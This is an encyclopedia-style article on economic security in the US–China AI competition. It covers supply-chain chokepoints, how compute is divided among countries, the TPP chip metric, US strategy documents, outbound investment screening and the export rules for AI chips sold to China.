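# Economic security as a goal in national strategies for advanced AI competition

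## What economic security means and how AI compute became part of it

Economic security is a state's aim of keeping its economy safe from coercion, supply cut-offs and the loss of key technology. Some governments also include growth and industrial strength. The idea is older than artificial intelligence, but over the past few years the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union have all made AI a central part of it. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, has become part of it too. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. The rough reasoning is that industry, science and armed forces will depend more and more on AI, which needs compute, and that only a few companies in a few countries can supply it, so those countries can cut off other states' access.

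The scope of the term is disputed. *U.S. Economic Security* (2025), written by a bipartisan task force that the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations convened, says that in its broadest sense the term covers anything in the economy that affects national security. The task force recognized that this definition excludes almost nothing, because most economic activity affects national security in some way. It focused instead on market failures and named two, a shortage of private capital in strategically important fields and supply chains too concentrated in unfriendly countries. It added that governments have an essential part in limiting the spread of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

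Even the narrower version combines different aims, and a country can achieve one without the others. One aim is freedom from coercive dependence, meaning that no foreign government can extract concessions by threatening to withhold something the country needs. A state with second-rate technology can achieve this if it has stockpiles and a spare supplier. Another aim is to preserve a technological lead, which a country can fail to do even if it improves every year, because its rivals may improve faster. A third is a strong domestic industrial base, meaning factories, skilled workers and know-how at home, whether or not anybody is threatening to cut off imports.

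If an American company sells AI chips to China, the revenue helps the American industrial base, but the sale narrows the American lead. It may also keep Chinese buyers dependent on an American supplier, which gives Washington leverage later. Calling the sale "good for economic security" therefore means very little without specifying which of these effects is meant. The Council on Foreign Relations task force specified its primary objective, which was American leadership in what it called foundational technologies (AI, quantum technology and biotechnology).

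### From COCOM to the strategies of the 2020s

Western governments coordinated controls on technology exports long before anyone trained a large AI model. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), an informal, non-treaty body in Paris. Members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each government licensed its own exporters. All members had to consent to an exception for a listed item. Some controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold it computer-guided milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Because the two blocs traded little advanced technology, COCOM members could restrict their exports without much fear that Moscow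 would retaliate by withholding its own.

*Economic Statecraft* (1985), by the political scientist David Baldwin, offers a way to judge such measures. It treats trade restrictions, aid and sanctions as tools of foreign policy alongside diplomacy and force. Baldwin objected to asking simply whether sanctions "work" and argued for comparing them with the government's other options, including the costs and chances of success of each. The Council on Foreign Relations task force concluded that export controls can at best slow an adversary for a time. By Baldwin's standard, controls on AI chips may still be worthwhile if their costs are low and no other policy would achieve the same delay.

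The recent wave of economic security policy had several causes. One was China's decision to cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, during a dispute between the two countries. The task force put more weight on three later causes: the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted supply chains; Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which exposed Europe's dependence on Russian energy; and Chinese subsidies aimed at dominating advanced industries. Japan passed an economic security law in 2022, and the European Union published a strategy in 2023. The United States most forcefully made compute part of economic security policy in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

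### Weaponised interdependence

Unlike COCOM's members, today's governments cannot assume that they and their rivals barely need each other. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that such dependence does not tend to even out, because large networks tend to grow hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. Payments, data and manufactured parts all travel through such networks, and a government with authority over a hub has power over everyone who relies on it. This argument challenged the view of many scholars that mutual dependence was reassuring because neither side could threaten much if both would lose from a rupture.

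Such a government can order the hub to exclude an opponent, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub and learn who deals with whom. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell.

A government with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman tested this on two networks. In financial messaging, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies could both monitor traffic and cut other states off, so long as they agreed. The United States could monitor the internet even without its allies, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut off. Market size and military strength were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain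 the difference.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Because the advantage lies in bargaining, a government may get what it wants from a chokepoint without closing it.

Both effects carry over to compute. A licence requirement for chips is a chokepoint, and a cloud company's record of who rented which machines, and for how long, is a small panopticon if the government can demand to see it. The picture of a single dominant state carries over less well. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two of the liberal scholars Farrell and Newman were answering, had argued that networks have several possible hubs and that asymmetries shrink as others fill the gaps. The AI supply chain partly supports their argument, since it has many hubs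 and no single state controls them all.

### Who controls the AI supply chain

The fullest recent survey is *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. It compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, which consists of the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. This grouping makes the Western position look somewhat stronger than it is, because it assumes that all of these governments would act together.

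China controls the beginning of the supply chain. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, and refining matters more than mining here because ore from elsewhere often passes through Chinese plants. Even materials used in tiny quantities can be important. Germanium, a by-product of zinc production, goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium. New supply comes slowly, since a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Rhodium Group.

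The position reverses at the next step, the machines that make chips. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Shorter wavelengths draw finer patterns, and makers of the most advanced chips rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Japan is a leading source of wafers and photoresist, and the G7+ countries have a monopoly on chip design software. Foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market, but the gap-filling that Keohane and Nye expected has begun. Since mid-2024, China's five largest toolmakers have grown by about 36% a year, while the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign firms have fallen by about 3% a year.

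Chip design is mostly American. Chips from Nvidia, which designs them but leaves the manufacturing to others, supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with Google and Amazon providing much of the remainder. But one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Some people in Taiwan regard this concentration as protection against attack. China's main alternative is SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei using a "7-nanometre" process (smaller numbers mean newer processes). TSMC's capacity in newer processes is more than 11 times SMIC and Huawei's capacity at 7 nanometres.

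Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes high-bandwidth memory as stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and supply it with data. Without a fast enough supply, the processor has to wait. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have roughly 85% of the market for this memory, and Micron of the United States has the rest. Memory may now limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million under generous ones. Those processors also need high-bandwidth memory to become finished AI chips, and China's own supplier, CXMT, has yet to prove that it can make this memory in volume.

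Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, is another bottleneck, and Taiwan has much of the advanced capacity. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging can delay the finished product, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks all three as well as completed chips.

The finished chips go into data centres, where the American position is very strong. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. In 2025, American AI firms spent about ten times as much on data centres as Chinese firms did, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. American firms still buy from China, which supplies 30% of printed circuit boards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations task force.

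China has an advantage in electricity. By 2030 it should have enough to run the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double what Rhodium Group projects for the United States. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing, so on Huawei's hardware that electricity would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American data centres. Electricity therefore will not limit China's AI computing, but it cannot make up for a lack of chips.

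Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2025, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States was mainly one of compute. Yet Rhodium Group found that while the gap in infrastructure widened, Chinese firms narrowed the gap in model capability through better algorithms, smuggled chips and training on the outputs of American models. Compute is clearly an advantage, but how much capability it yields varies.

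### How the world's compute is divided

No official register of AI chips exists, so every national share is an estimate that depends on how the chips are counted. The research institute Epoch AI built the estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* from customs and production data, so they count chips by where they ended up. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts them by who bought them.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
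|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has gone since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Where AI compute was in April 2025 (Epoch AI, cited by Rhodium Group) | 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI; Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | under 24%, including other American owners |

The shares in the first two rows, 15% and 10%, were calculated with different methods, so they don't show a Chinese decline. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up about a third of China's compute. It also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent, which may be outside China, as when a company leases a data centre in Malaysia. All the estimates leave little compute for countries other than the US and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put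 the combined American and Chinese share of the compute behind frontier systems at about 90%, and call every other country a "dependent state" to some degree. They also worry about dependence on the models themselves, because in June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

Governments that want to control chips also need a way to say how powerful one chip is. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

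**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Chipmakers usually advertise the doubled figure, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each value. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale.

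Take Nvidia's H200. Working with 8-bit numbers it performs 1,978.9 trillion operations per second, according to the technical notes of Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist:

**1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831**

At 16 bits the speed halves, to 989.4 trillion operations per second, so the TPP is almost the same. But NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which would mean a TPP of about 31,664. The larger figure assumes that two of every four values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The chip does no more arithmetic than before, as Lockwood points out in *peak FLOPS*. The export rules use the lower rate. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on dual-use goods, names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP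 below 21,000. The higher rate would put the H200 far above that.

TPP does not account for memory capacity or speed. The H200 is essentially the older H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP, although the H200 is better for many AI tasks. BIS therefore set a separate limit on memory bandwidth in the same rule.

### Protecting, promoting and partnering

The European Union's 2023 strategy sorts the tools of economic security into three groups, a scheme that works well enough for other governments too. One group, protection, covers tools that keep technology and assets from potential adversaries. These include export controls on goods, sanctions, and screening of both foreign investment in sensitive domestic companies and domestic investment in a rival country's sensitive companies.

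Promoting means building capacity at home through subsidies, tax credits, public purchasing and research funds. The United States, for instance, has offered a 25% tax credit on investment in chip factories. Partnering means doing either of these with other countries, through common export controls, joint investment in mines, or a shared market large enough to keep a non-Chinese supplier in business. Rhodium Group thinks a shared market is decisive, because no single Western market can match the demand that lets Chinese producers cut their costs.

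The categories overlap. A tariff protects a home market to promote production there, and its cost may fall on a partner. A government can also combine all three by selling AI chips to an ally on condition that the ally adopt its export controls. The distinction still matters for timing, because a ministry can issue an export control in weeks, while a mine or a chip factory takes years to build. A government that restricts first and builds later is open to retaliation in the meantime.

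### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting. Since Glenn Snyder's work around 1960, scholars have distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes the action unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the opponent in response. The distinction comes from nuclear strategy but fits trade quite well. A country with a large stockpile of germanium and a second supplier deters an embargo by denial, because the embargo would achieve little. A country that threatens an embargo of its own in return is relying on punishment.

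Punishment is quicker to arrange, but the threat of it is harder to make believable because it also hurts the country that inflicts it. It still seems to work sometimes. The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing controlled chipmaking machines in China. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing is trying to deter such measures and could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that toolmakers need.

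Compute also matters for military deterrence. If AI makes armed forces better at finding targets, moving supplies and breaking into networks, the side with more compute may be able to persuade the other that an attack would fail. The Council on Foreign Relations task force makes a similar argument, warning that a Chinese army with superior AI could anticipate enemy movements and dominate the battlefield. It presents this as a scenario and doesn't measure how much military advantage a given amount of compute provides. The link between compute and military advantage is much less certain than the link between compute and commercial advantage.

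A further difficulty is what John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. When one state makes itself safer, it can make another less safe. The other responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when defensive measures look just like offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. The first condition is a problem for compute because the same data centre can serve a drug company or an air force, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Similarly, a state that builds a chip factory to survive an embargo is also freer to impose one.

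The severity of the dilemma depends partly on each government's aim. Two rivals can in principle both be free from coercion if each builds up stocks and alternatives, but they cannot both lead. The task force defines its goal as American leadership, and it quotes Xi Jinping telling Chinese scientists to "seize the strategic heights of technological competition". Both goals go beyond freedom from coercion. When the United States restricted exports of chips in 2022 and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, each could describe its own step as protection, and each had some reason not to believe the other.

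## The United States: economic security as the basis of national security

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the US government has less reason than other governments to fear being cut off from it. It worries more about losing its lead and about American firms' dependence on minerals and parts from China. The Trump administration explained its approach in three documents between July 2025 and August 2026: a plan for AI, a general security strategy, and a strategy for science and technology. In all three, it treats military strength as dependent on economic and technological strength, but it gives AI a different role in each.

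### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", from chips to models to applications, will set the world's standards and benefit economically and militarily. This argument is as much about market share as about having the best model. The plan offers no evidence for the claimed military benefit. It also compares the contest to the space race, but names no endpoint equivalent to the Moon landing.

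Much of the plan concerns removing obstacles to AI. Federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder it, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary funding. The White House also proposes to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, open federal land to them, and bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. It also wants to keep adversaries' technology out of the data centres and the power and telecoms networks that serve them.

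The main US tool against rivals is denying them compute. The White House wants to explore location checks on AI chips to verify that they are not in countries of concern. It also wants export controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, many of which existing controls do not cover. If allies sell China products that American firms are barred from selling, Washington could impose secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its dealings with a third. It could also use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

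The plan recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to compute in a national emergency. It also recommends regular comparisons of how widely American and rival security services use AI. These comparisons matter because the White House thinks slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, may now be limiting AI's benefits. If so, a country could lead in models and still gain little military advantage from them.

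### Six components of economic security

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, published in November 2025, is much broader. It calls economic security "fundamental to national security" and divides it into six components.

| Component | Main aims | Does AI appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced trade | Smaller trade deficits, fewer barriers to American exports, an end to dumping | No |
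| Supply chains and materials | Independent access to the goods that defence and the economy need | No, though intelligence agencies are to watch technological advances abroad |
| Reindustrialisation | Factories at home, with the help of tariffs and new technology | Not by name, only "critical and emerging technology sectors" |
| Defence industrial base | Cheap defences against drones and missiles, and modern weapons at scale | No |
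| Energy dominance | More oil, gas, coal and nuclear power | Yes, as a technological advantage that cheap energy helps to maintain |
| Financial dominance | Continued American leadership in capital markets and digital finance | No |

AI therefore appears once, as one of several reasons to produce cheap energy. Compute doesn't appear, and chips come up only later, in a passage on Taiwan. AI is more prominent in the rest of the strategy. One of its five core foreign policy interests is for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". The White House also counts AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power. The Council on Foreign Relations task force, by contrast, made leadership in AI part of its main objective for economic security.

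The strategy also contains two standards of independence. On supply chains, the White House cites Alexander Hamilton for the view that the country must never depend on "any outside power" for core components. On reindustrialisation, it aims only to avoid relying on a present or potential adversary. The difference may not matter much for steel, but it matters a great deal for AI, because American companies depend on Taiwan for chip manufacturing, the Netherlands for lithography and South Korea for memory. This dependence violates the first standard but not the second, and only the second seems achievable for advanced chips in the near future.

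The strategy is also in tension with the Action Plan. The plan made global dominance in AI a national goal, and four months later, in November, the strategy rejected global domination as an "ill-fated concept". The two positions are compatible if dominance means winning customers rather than ruling countries. But foreign governments that run their hospitals and ministries on American models may be less reassured by this distinction than the US government is.

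### A narrower strategy for science and technology

The third document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), came out on 18 August 2026. It was the first with that title since 1995, as Willrich (2026) notes in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. Congress had asked for it in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which requires a strategy on the nation's "economic security, science, research, and innovation". The document covers only part of what Congress requested. It concentrates on military capability, homeland defence and other direct links to national security, and treats economic policy mostly as support for these.

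The White House has three priorities for the battlefield. It wants the United States to have "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, and a "competitive advantage" in the "rapidly evolving area" of AI and autonomy. It doesn't explain the difference in wording, but the weaker phrase fits AI, which rivals can copy more easily than submarines.

Here AI also contributes to deterrence by denial, since an attacker has less to gain if the country has backup systems, secure networks and supply chains free of adversaries. The White House also presents leadership in AI as insurance against surprise. It argues that the United States should lead even while the military consequences are unclear, because artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". This case for leadership is more careful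 than the Action Plan's because it doesn't depend on the lead being permanent.

The strategy also allows for restraint in areas where rivals can agree to hold back, as they have with biological weapons and with weapons of mass destruction in space. Agencies must assess where the United States should compete, where it should deny advantage to others, and where it would benefit from mutual restraint. The White House does not propose restraint in AI, but its reasoning could allow for it, since the administration wants to avoid contests in which each side can easily cancel the other's gains.

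The strategy relies mostly on older instruments, including research funding, faster military procurement, security checks on researchers, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The strategy also promises to tighten some export controls and loosen others, but its examples are drones and missile technology rather than AI chips.

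### The "virtuous cycle"

The 2025 strategy contains the administration's clearest account of how economic and military strength support each other. In its chapter on Asia, the White House describes a "virtuous cycle", which runs roughly like this:

1. Strong American and allied forces deter China from starting a war in the Indo-Pacific.
2. Deterrence gives Washington room for "more disciplined economic action", such as balancing trade, limiting it to non-sensitive goods and countering Chinese subsidies.
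3. That action leaves the United States with more resources.
4. The resources pay for deterrence over the long term.

Investment in military and dual-use technology, including AI, is one of the conditions the White House sets for making this work.

Deterrence can plausibly give Washington more economic freedom, because a government that feared an attack on an ally might hesitate to impose a tariff or an embargo that could provoke one. But China has answered American economic measures mainly with its own, and warships do not deter a ban on rare-earth exports. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the truce between Washington and Beijing as already shaky, with Beijing building up its own curbs on outbound investment. Washington's freedom to use economic measures depends at least as much on stockpiles and alternative suppliers as on its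 military forces. The White House partly acknowledges this when it lists threats to mineral supplies among the practices that must end.

The link from economic action to greater resources is the weakest. By the strategy's figures, Chinese exports to the United States have fallen from 4% of China's GDP in 2017 to slightly over 2%. Yet China's exports to low-income countries doubled between 2020 and 2024, and Chinese goods still reach American buyers through Mexico and other countries. Tariffs evidently redirected trade, but the strategy does not estimate whether they made the United States richer.

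It does forecast that the economy could grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. If these are current dollars, growth of 4% a year, including inflation, would bring the economy to $40 trillion in a little over seven years. Reaching that figure would therefore be weak evidence that the trade policy had worked. Some economic measures also have an immediate cost. In 2025, new export restrictions were expected to reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, according to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

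As for the last link, a richer country can afford more deterrence, but Congress has to vote the money, factories have to produce the weapons and armed forces have to learn to use them. The White House complains about slow procurement and about using expensive defences against cheap drones. Growth in the 2030s would also come too late to pay for deterrence in 2027.

Deterrence also depends on relative military strength. The White House wants a "genuinely mutually advantageous" economic relationship with Beijing, which would give both countries more to spend on their forces. For the cycle of economic growth and deterrence to shift the military balance in its favor, the United States must gain more than China does or turn its gains into military power more effectively. AI might help with either, but the strategy does not estimate how much, and the concern about slow adoption in the Action Plan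 suggests that neither would happen automatically.

### From the largest possible lead to dominance

The idea that the United States should stay far ahead in AI is older than this administration. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

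Under a sliding scale, the technology that a rival may buy improves as the American frontier advances, so the gap stays about the same. Under a fixed limit, the gap widens every year as American chips improve. Sullivan also said that sanctions had reduced Russia to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as deny it technology.

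Sullivan's doctrine covered only computing, biotechnology and clean energy, on the theory that a small share of technologies would decide most of the outcome. The Trump administration has kept the first two and replaced clean energy with energy dominance, which puts oil, gas and coal alongside nuclear power. Sullivan also wanted the United States to be the first choice of the world's best scientists. The 2025 strategy warns against opening the labour market in the name of "global talent", although the 2026 science strategy again calls for attracting top foreign researchers in critical fields.

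The larger change is in how success is defined. Sullivan measured it by the United States' lead over its competitors, which denying them technology can widen. The Action Plan also counts the size of the American AI ecosystem, which grows when foreigners buy American products. The two aims conflict when the customer is also a competitor, as they did in January 2026, when the administration eased its licensing policy for sales of some advanced AI chips to China. That decision is hard to defend by Sullivan's standard but can make sense if the goal is market share. The administration has kept many of Biden's policy instruments, including subsidies for chip factories and controls on chipmaking equipment, and has gone further than he did in controlling what Americans may invest in.

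### Screening American investment in Chinese AI

Export controls can block chip shipments, but they do not stop an American venture fund from financing a Chinese company that wants to design a replacement. The fund may provide advice, contacts and recruits as well as money. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, cites these "intangible benefits" as part of the reason for screening such investments.

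The programme began with an executive order that Biden signed in August 2023. The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. They require investors to notify the Treasury of some deals and prohibit others that pose a more acute threat.

A later president could have revoked the order, which relied on emergency economic powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The programme gained its own statute on 18 December 2025, when the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law as part of the annual defence bill. The Act adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the older rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by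 13 March 2027. As of early December 2026, the older rules still applied. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. It will lapse after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com.

The Treasury proposed replacement rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The current rules sort AI investments by what the system is for and how much compute was used to train it. The proposal would drop both tests and prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, a term that covers agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Rhodium Group attributes the change to how quickly the technology is developing, which makes it hard to identify advanced models using any single benchmark.

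If an American fund wants to invest $1 million in a Chinese start-up whose AI model steers warehouse robots, the current rules require its lawyers to find out how the start-up trained the model and who might use it. Under the proposal, they would only need to establish that the start-up is Chinese and developed an AI system. This test would be simpler and would cover cheaply trained but capable models that the current rules could miss. It would also cover many products with no obvious military use.

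Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases. But it would also cover companies outside China that a Chinese person can control or direct. Rhodium Group connects this broader coverage to Manus, an AI start-up whose move from China to Singapore made it hard for the Treasury to justify reviewing an American investment in the company.

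Evidence of the programme's effects is thin. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, but that number does not show how many deals investors abandoned or never considered, or whether Chinese companies found the money elsewhere. Enforcement may also be weak. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). If European investors can still invest in the same companies, the ban may change who owns Chinese AI companies more than how fast Chinese AI develops. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

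### Does a temporary lead buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against using the race with China as a reason to deregulate AI. He calls the policy of winning first and dealing with safety later the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

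Abiri's evidence on the first point comes largely from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and the movement of researchers between companies and countries.

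These numbers probably overstate the convergence, because scores on a test with a maximum bunch together as models approach it. Since 2023 Chinese models have never led the frontier or fallen much more than a year behind it. The American lead has therefore been short but persistent, contrary both to hopes of a lead that rivals cannot challenge and to claims that the lead disappears. Abiri accepts that a year's lead could justify some sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as time to secure critical infrastructure. But he thinks it more likely that rivals would acquire the same dangerous capabilities months later, while the risks of careless deployment remained.

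His evidence for the second point is more indirect. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker facing an emissions limit is only loosely comparable to an AI developer facing mandatory tests before release. On the third point, he warns of cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Both countries would be harmed, since each government cites the other's speed as a reason to relax its own rules. For example, China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

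The administration's defenders begin with the danger of losing the AI race. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States had to win it to remain the world's leading economic and military power, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Those who think a lead can last point to data centres that cost billions, export controls that keep the best chips from rivals, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. Others argue that American restraint would not bind China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, though he also warned of grave threats from AI itself.

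The Action Plan does include some safety measures. It calls for research on how models work and for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. But the model tests would be done "in partnership" with developers, and the plan does not propose making release depend on the results. The dispute is therefore over whether the government should be able to delay the release of a dangerous model. Defenders of the plan's approach would have to show that such delays would harm security more than they help it, and none of the three strategies makes that comparison.

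## Selling AI chips to China: the US controls and the January 2026 rule

The conflict between a larger lead and a larger market is sharpest in sales of AI chips to China, on which the US has reversed its policy more than once. BIS introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and BIS applied a "presumption of denial", which means that it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant one.

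The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the scale of computing power now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but equally fast AI arithmetic. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800 by dropping the test for link speed. It also added a test for performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, so that nobody could stay under the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

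Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, 15% of the H100's, but it had faster memory than the H100. This made it better at running models than one would expect from its TPP, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. The 2022 rule covered tools for making advanced memory and processors at about 14 nanometres and below. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting factories in China that make such chips. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, and in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of tool to the US controls.

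*AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, suggests that chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue. Unlike a finished chip, which gives China compute today, a machine lets it make chips for years. Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, credits American and Dutch cooperation since 2019 with keeping extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. But he says that American firms still sell China other tools from sites abroad, and that Dutch and Japanese companies still provide tools, parts and servicing.

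### The H20 and the government's share

In April 2025, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

This payment is hard to justify on security grounds. Charging 15% would not reduce any help the H20 gave the Chinese military, and if the chip was harmless, there was no security reason to charge anything. A levy might reduce sales a little, but the administration did not present that as its purpose. The question soon became less pressing because Nvidia sold very few H20s after Chinese regulators summoned it over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

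On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, to "approved customers" in China. The US government's share of sales would rise to 25%.

### The limits on power and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. For chips within two limits, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so BIS can still reject an application that meets every condition. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year.

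Under the January 2026 rule, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes, though Nvidia made it only for China |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes |
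| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just high enough to allow AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200. They seem to be based on which products the administration wanted to allow, rather than on any estimate of the level at which a chip becomes dangerous.
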